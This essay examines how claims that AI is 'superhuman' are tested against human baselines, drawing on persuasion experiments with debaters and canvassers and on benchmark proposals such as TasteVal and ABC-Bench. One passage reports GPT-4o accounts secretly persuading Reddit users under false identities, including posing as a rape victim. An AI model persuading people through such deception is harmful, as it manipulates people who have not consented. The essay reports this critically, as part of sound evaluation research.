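Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a ratio of 2.7. Hackenburg and colleagues first described the AI as nearly three times as effective, and then, in the abstract of a later version, as more than three times as effective. Neither multiple is very reliable, because the interval for the canvassers' own effect runs from 0 to 12.8 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence is much more reliable. With that lead, the ratio would be over six if the canvassers really raised the average gift by 2 pence, and under two if they raised it by 12 pence.

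### Facts, length and speed

To find out why the AI won, Hackenburg and colleagues made it write like the debaters, who averaged 51 words a message and took 92 seconds over each. Delaying the replies was easy, but the models didn't keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. If the debaters' average is E, the AI's average so far is M, and the share of the conversations already collected is p, the next day's target is

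(E − pM) / (1 − p).

For example, if the AI averaged 61 words over the first half of the experiment, its target for the rest would be (51 − 30.5) / 0.5, or 41 words. The lengths matched on average, though not message by message.

Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The people it talked to rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, with both ratings falling by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about seven points, and it seemed more human to them. The coached debaters tied with this limited version of the AI.

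The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when length and speed were equal. But length, speed and the number of facts all changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Because these debaters had been coached, the tie also doesn't by itself show how far the limits alone would have closed the gap.

Some separate evidence suggests that facts matter most. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the remaining difference between people and AI was 0.9 points one way or 1.4 the other, depending on whether they included the slowed-down AI, and neither difference was statistically significant. But persuaders who use more facts may differ in other ways too. The researchers had also instructed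 every model to persuade by giving information, so it isn't surprising that models persuaded more when they gave more of it. They also counted any claim that someone could check, whether or not it was true. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

The earlier studies fit this explanation less well, perhaps because it doesn't take many facts to beat amateurs. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep to a sentence or two at each stage, so it wrote less than its human opponents, but it still beat them when it had personal facts. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and people wrote about 14, but Liu and colleagues found only weak evidence that length explained Claude's success. Words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", predicted it better.

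If the number of facts is what beats the experts, practice may not help them much. At 51 words a turn over a median of seven turns, the slowed-down AI wrote about 360 words, or roughly one claim every 30 words. At that rate, a person making 37 claims would need about 1,100 words, which means typing nearly 80 words a minute for the whole 14 minutes, with no time to think or read the replies. Denser writing, dictation or pasting from prepared notes would help. Otherwise, people are limited partly by how fast they can type, and the AI's advantage there is closer to the calculator's advantage at long sums than to a better understanding of people.

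The donation experiment didn't test a slowed-down AI, so nobody knows whether the AI would keep its lead under the same limits. The AI was told to explain what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including six it hadn't been told to use. They also found it more empathetic. The AI may have been better at everything, or people who had just decided to give money may have thought well of whoever had asked them.

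### What the experts were expert at

A competitive debater speaks aloud, against an opponent, to judges who decide which side argued better. The judges don't have to change their own minds about the monarchy. Finding good arguments quickly helps in both settings, but a debater has little reason to learn what persuades one particular stranger they can't see or hear. The winners of the online tournament have less impressive credentials, but they may be the more relevant experts because the researchers chose them for their success at online persuasion.

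Canvassers do persuade strangers one at a time, and the 19 in the policy experiment had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They usually find out at once whether they have succeeded, so they have had the kind of practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for real skill. But they practiced by talking to people on doorsteps, in the street or by telephone. In the experiment they had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or learn anything from the other person's, much as the chick sexers working from photographs couldn't vary their pressure on a live bird.

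It is unclear how much less persuasive the professional fundraisers were because they had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive by voice or in person. They also point to studies in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. These results make a large effect less likely, but they don't measure how typing affects professional fundraisers.

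The request was unfamiliar too. The canvassers' firm had worked for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023 and raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. In the experiment, the most anyone could give was £1, which the researchers had just provided. At £140 an hour, a canvasser's ten-minute conversation cost about £23 and raised about six pence. The canvassers could make little use of their usual skill at judging whom to approach, getting people to stop and settling on an amount.

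### Persuasion outside the experiment

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but thinks persuading an attentive person is the easy part. Participants were paid for their attention and couldn't end the conversation until the second turn. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to get people's attention first. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter using language models and $100 using traditional methods. On that estimate, language models are cheaper, but by much less than a factor of three.

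Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, is more sceptical. He calls the experimental set-ups contrived and thinks the donation result is overstated, because giving away a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise describe the £1 decision as low-stakes and warn that results may differ for votes or large gifts. They add that conditions like theirs would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

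The larger disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention, swaying whole populations and inventing ideologies. To be "genuinely superhuman" by his standard, an AI must be meaningfully better, in several important ways, than people such as Henry Kissinger at diplomacy or Bill Clinton at talking politics in person. He places current AI between the median person and the median professional, mainly because he sees so little effect in the world. That effect is weak evidence about ability, since it also depends on how many people use AI to persuade and whether platforms let them. But he is right that a typed conversation tests only a small part of what people like Kissinger and Clinton were good at.

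One of his examples comes closer to testing AI against practised people in their usual setting. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it in writing. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts there using OpenAI's GPT-4o, which according to Linch did better than about 98% of real users. That still leaves the top 2%, who may be the best people in the world at this exact task. The accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim, so the result partly reflects deception that most human users would not engage in.

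### How much the word can cover

Hackenburg (2026) previewed the experiments in a March 2026 talk called *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". The paper's original title claimed only that AI systems "out-persuade expert humans", and the later version added "in text-based dialogue". The narrower title fits the evidence better. The experiments support the claim that frontier models are more persuasive on average than debaters and canvassers who prepared and had good reason to try, in live, typed conversations of about 15 minutes with paid strangers.

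These findings are weaker evidence about the best individuals. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, or roughly 50 for each of the 19 canvassers. If the results of single conversations vary by 20 points, one canvasser's average could easily be off by five points in either direction. That is nearly as much as the AI's lead, so a canvasser who was as good as the AI would be hard to identify.

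Within that channel, though, "superhuman" has better support for persuasion than for guessing a blogger's gender. The people had relevant skills and money at stake, and the debaters had also practiced against the AI that beat them. If the AI wins by supplying more facts than anyone can type, training people further probably won't change the result, but letting both sides speak might.

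## Proposals for fixing and reporting the human standard

AI research has no agreed rule for choosing which humans to compare a system with, so Hackenburg and colleagues had to decide for themselves which persuaders to test. Several researchers have proposed rules, which differ in whom they count and how much training they assume. Some set no standard when nobody practises the task.

### The unspecified human

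*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the unclear human standard in definitions of AGI. A claim that a system is "better than a human" can't be scored until the claimant specifies which humans and which tasks. The threshold depends on whether the comparison is with the median adult, a well-educated adult, an expert or the whole human population. A claimant who doesn't specify the group in advance can choose the most favourable one after seeing the results.

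Aguilera Briones grades definitions on how well they state their standard. A definition rates "high" if the standard comes with conditions precise enough to test, and "partial" if it names a group but leaves out details such as occupation, cost or quality of work. It rates "low" if the standard is implicit or if someone could choose it afterwards. Definitions that only require matching or exceeding "human" performance rate low, and DeepMind's percentile levels rate partial. The standard doesn't have to be human, since a precise absolute threshold could also rate high.

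Naming the human comparison group isn't always enough, because the result can also depend on the choice of tasks. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. If the speaker can choose the tasks, the claim may well succeed. Another definition requires systems to match the same well-educated adult in ten areas of ability, and the systems tested against it in 2025 fell short, notably in long-term memory. These grades are one person's judgement of a handful of definitions, and no independent graders have checked them, but the grading rule is easy to apply to other claims.

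Even researchers who describe their human baseline often measure it badly. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites three common faults from a 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues, *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency*. Researchers use small or convenience samples, give people and models different test items, and don't report uncertainty. SuperGLUE used different items for people and models on seven of its ten tasks.

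### A representative sample of adults

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tests of each faculty to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). The sample is limited to these adults because people usually develop the knowledge and abilities they need in real life by adulthood and through schooling. They would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the system. The system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

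This would be an untrained baseline, since nobody would practise the tests, but a much better one than most. It would avoid the convenient samples that Wei and colleagues criticise, and it would give the whole spread of human scores instead of an average.

A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each faculty, but it may match fewer than half the sample on all ten at once. Burnell and colleagues' statement that such a system can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample may therefore be true only of each faculty separately. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be below the median on all of them, and a system just above the median would outperform only those people on every faculty. People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, so the real share would be larger, but it could still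 be well under half. The problem is much smaller at the 99th percentile. At most 1% of people beat that system on any one faculty, so at least 90% of the sample lose to it on all ten.

A representative sample is also unlikely to include the best people at an unusual task. Even a random sample of 1,000 GeoGuessr players would have about a 90% chance of including nobody from the Champion Division, the top 0.01%. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny of a system that reached the 99th percentile on everything.

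Sample size also limits how strong a claim can be. If nobody in a random sample of 299 people beats a system, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the population would. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million people, and no sample could establish that a system beats everyone.

Percentiles can be very misleading when samples are small. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models with biologists on three computer-based tasks. On one task, six of the models reached the 100th percentile of the experts, which appears to match the top level on DeepMind's ladder. But only nine biologists had a score on that task, so the result is compatible with as many as 28% of similar biologists doing better than those models.

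Sometimes beginners are the right comparison class. ARC-AGI-3 tests how people and systems cope with an unfamiliar game, so people who have practised the game are the wrong comparison. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing such games, reports that the organisers recruited 486 members of the public, and that ten people tried each game for the first time without specific instructions. A claim that a system beats beginners doesn't depend on how well people could play after training.

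The choice of statistic still matters. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the players who completed it. If four of the ten complete it, the baseline is the third-lowest number of actions among those four (the upper of the two middle counts), and the six who failed don't affect it. This standard is harder to meet than a typical beginner's performance.

### Everyone alive

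Romero and colleagues want to compare AI systems with the whole world population. On their scale, the difficulty of a test question is

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3. A system that can handle level 3 is doing what one person in a thousand can do.

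The scale starts from written descriptions of 18 kinds of demand, such as attention and knowledge. A language model uses them to rate each question from 0 to 5 on every kind. Romero and colleagues then check whether each one-step increase in rating makes success ten times rarer. For each kind of demand, they take the questions on which it is the main difficulty, estimate p for each question, and convert p to a level using base 10. They average the levels at each rating and fit a straight line through the averages. If the line's slope is m, the base for that kind of demand is 10^m. A slope of 1 gives the expected base of 10, and a slope of 0.7 gives a base of about 5.

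The bases turn out to be very different, so the same level means different things for different abilities:

| Ability | Estimated base | People who would succeed at level 5 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, such as the length of a text | 32 | 1 in 34 million |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Metacognition (judging one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 13,500 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,500 |
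| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | Nearly everyone |

The rarest of these figures come from extending a fitted line far beyond what an ordinary test could measure. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so questions with higher ratings came out easier. Romero and colleagues suspect they had too few difficult examples.

Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so p is also an estimate. The data come from international school tests (PISA and TIMSS), an open reasoning test called ICAR, a British health study and a set of questions designed for language models. A language model estimates the worldwide success rate on each question from the question's text, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. It allows for differences in age, education, health and language, and for how much people forget after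 leaving school.

Romero and colleagues can't check these estimates against the world, so they check them within each test. They give a language model the results of one subgroup, such as the women or the people from one country, and ask it to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average, compared with about seven for using the subgroup's own success rate. On TIMSS, the predictions did worse than the subgroup rates, with correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the full results, compared with about 0.83.

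The TIMSS result is the more worrying of the two. The adjustment made the ranking of questions worse, and because TIMSS covers many countries, it is closer to the problem of extrapolating to the whole world. Romero and colleagues found that errors grew with cultural distance, but they expect better models and data to help.

Even perfect estimates would not separate talent from opportunity. If one person in a thousand has learned a trade, a routine question about it is at about level 3, even though everyone in the trade can answer it. A system that answers it can do something few people can do, but that may not be hard for people to learn.

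### Experts who have prepared

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a much more demanding comparison class. It measures how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight machine-learning problems. The model proposes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model uses the agent's report to decide what to try next.

The human baseline came from 24 researchers with experience directly related to the problems, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review, but saw only a general summary of the problem at that stage. At least two researchers then attempted each problem with the same coding agent and the same limits on time and computing as the models. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments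 or interpret results. The baseline uses only the best attempt on each problem.

Taking the best attempt is less demanding than it sounds. If each researcher worked on one problem, each problem had three attempts on average. The best of three people is, on average, at about the 75th percentile of the group they are drawn from, and it would take 99 people for the best to average the 99th percentile. TasteVal's baseline therefore represents a good, well-prepared expert, but probably not the best in the field.

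The biologists in ABC-Bench had less help. They needed a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, plus at least one year of laboratory work and two years of Python programming. They averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks, and individual scores varied considerably. Liu and colleagues suspect the biologists would have done better with feedback on their first task before they attempted the others. Some might then have spent less time on background research and more on checking their answers. Liu and colleagues also note that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert.

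Liu and colleagues also think the test format may have held the biologists back. The tasks required writing code, which suits AI models, but for two of the tasks an expert would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand. They therefore recommend letting people use their usual tools, even if the AI has different ones. This conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' proposal to give both sides the same conditions.

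Whether to test people under the same conditions as the system or with their usual tools depends on the question. Identical conditions make sense for comparing a particular ability, such as memory, which web search would obscure. But someone deciding whether a model can do a biologist's job needs to know how well biologists do it in their usual way. If researchers can run only one test, letting people use their own tools is safer for a claim of "superhuman", because an unfamiliar format can lower people's scores and make the system look better than it is.

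### A limit instead of people

Researchers can also measure systems against a theoretical limit. Varshney and colleagues describe this as an alternative to comparing systems with people, whose performance varies between individuals and across history. For example, a communication system that operates within 0.0045 decibels of its limit is nearly as good as possible, however well or badly people communicate through noise. Varshney and colleagues warn, however, that a known limit can become a goal in itself, and that researchers pursuing it can gain too much momentum to regulate themselves.

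Comparing a system with the theoretical optimum requires no assumptions about training, because the standard includes no people. But the comparison doesn't show whether the system is better than people unless someone tests them too. Varshney and colleagues give examples of animals that come close to the optimum, including moose in a Michigan national park that choose almost the best possible diet. That result doesn't show that moose are better than people at choosing a diet.

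A few AI problems, such as flying without crashing and reconstructing the tree of life, have known limits on performance, but no known method reaches them.

Where researchers can't derive the limit, they can sometimes estimate it by repeating experiments. Another part of TasteVal asks models to predict the results of machine-learning experiments. Identical experiments give slightly different results because training involves random choices. To measure this randomness, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each. They found that it makes an average error of at least 0.211 on their scale unavoidable, while predicting that each result will match the last one gives an error of 0.608. Models have closed about half of that gap, so their error could still fall by up to about 0.2, an estimate that required no human predictors.

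### What each proposal gives for blog posts

Guessing a blogger's gender has no experts, so it shows how much each proposal depends on them:

| Proposal | People counted | Training assumed | Result for the gender task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults with secondary education | Ordinary schooling | A percentile among untrained people |
| Romero and colleagues | Everyone alive | Whatever people happen to have had | A number, but not a useful one |
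| Jaffe and Sherburn | The best of a few prepared experts | A research career and 4 to 16 hours of study | None, unless trained readers replace the experts |
| Varshney and colleagues | Nobody | None | None, because the limit is unknown |

A representative sample would be clearly better than five freelancers, because it would show how many ordinary adults could match the model's roughly 80% without practice. The test would need to be long, though, because luck spreads out the scores on a short one. If people's true accuracy averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of five points, only about one person in 740 would really be as good as the model, but about one in 70 would score that high on a test of 100 pairs.

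The world-population scale also gives an answer, but its formula doesn't correct for guessing. In a forced choice between two options, people who guess are right half the time, so p is about 0.5 even for a pair that nobody can judge. With a base of 10, a p of 0.5 corresponds to level 0.3. Almost every pair would therefore be at level 0.3 or below, among the easiest questions on the scale, even if people were only guessing.

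The TasteVal method can't give an answer as it stands, because there are no experts to recruit. An adapted version could recruit keen readers and pay them to study research on how men and women write. But Kahneman and Klein's theory suggests that reading alone isn't enough, so the readers should also practise on pairs of posts and see the answers. With that change, this would be the only one of the four methods that measures what training can do.

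The theoretical limit provides no answer. Repeating the experiment, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, would require finding many men and women who had independently written the same post, then counting how many were men.

### What a trained baseline costs

In TasteVal's human baseline, each expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay at $119 an hour, while an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, cost $282. If each of the 24 researchers made one attempt, the baseline cost about $219,000 in total. Preparation was a small part of the cost, since 4 to 16 hours of study at the same hourly rate costs between $476 and $1,904.

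Most human baselines are much cheaper. ABC-Bench paid biologists $200 per task for up to five hours' work, or about $6,800 for the 34 submissions it scored. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, used 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers. Each received $70 for a test that could take five hours, for a total of about $2,500.

A trained baseline for the gender task would cost more than that, but far less than TasteVal's. Suppose 20 readers earn $25 an hour and spend two minutes on each pair. Each reader could practise on 1,200 pairs in 40 hours, with the bloggers' self-reported genders as the correct answers. A final test of 400 pairs would take another 13 hours and measure each reader's accuracy to within four or five percentage points. The total would be about $27,000, the price of three expert attempts in TasteVal.

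If the final test is used to find the best reader, the top score among the 20 readers will probably reflect luck as well as skill. Researchers could use half of the pairs to choose the best reader and report that person's score on the other half, which would remove most of the luck without extra testing.

Whether the money is well spent depends on what the claim is for. Wen and colleagues only needed a task on which their annotators were poor supervisors, and $27,000 would be a lot to spend on justifying one word. AI companies, however, use ABC-Bench to judge whether their models could help people do harm. If its biologists scored below their real ability, the models may appear to add more to what people can already do than they really would. A few thousand dollars for practice and feedback therefore seems well spent.

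A trained baseline is also tied to one test. Romero and colleagues point out that a human score isn't much use once researchers modify the test or replace it with a harder one. Jaffe and Sherburn made their baseline more durable by keeping the tasks secret and choosing problems that allowed scores far above the experts'. For a test that will be obsolete in a year, it may be better to train a few people for a day first. If their scores are still rising then, it is too early to call the system superhuman. If their scores haven't risen, that is weak evidence that more training wouldn't help much, though chick sexers took months to become good.

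### A form of words

Reporting a human baseline properly takes almost no effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them and what qualifications those people had. It also asks for the people's scores, the resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

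Qualifications don't reveal how much practice people have had on the task itself. The ophthalmologists were highly qualified, but at telling a patient's sex from the retina they were beginners. A claim of "superhuman" should therefore state the training separately. This form covers the people, training, conditions and statistic:

> On [task], [system] scored [result] under [conditions]. [Number and kind of people], recruited by [method], scored [result] ([average, best individual, vote or other statistic]). They had [training on this task, time, tools and pay]. The 95% interval for the difference is [range].

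If a researcher can't fill in one of the brackets, they should write "not recorded" in it. For the 2025 gender claim, that would apply to the time and pay.

TasteVal's main claim is a good one to rewrite, because Jaffe and Sherburn give nearly all the details. They report that Opus 5.5 exceeds their expert baseline, with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3. This means that the model needed less than half as much computing time as the experts to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and on the other seven the multiplier was 2.25, with a 95% interval of 1.16 to 4.29. In the form above, the claim becomes:

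On seven machine-learning research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 44% as much computing time as people to reach the same score, averaged over six attempts per task (95% interval 23% to 86%). At least two researchers with experience in the field attempted each task, and the human figure is the best of their attempts. They had 4 to 16 hours of paid study beforehand and no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. Both sides had 40 hours of computing on one processor, up to 120 hours in total, and the same AI agent to write the code.

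That is too long for a headline. "Beats the best of a few well-prepared researchers" would fit, and it is more accurate than "superhuman".
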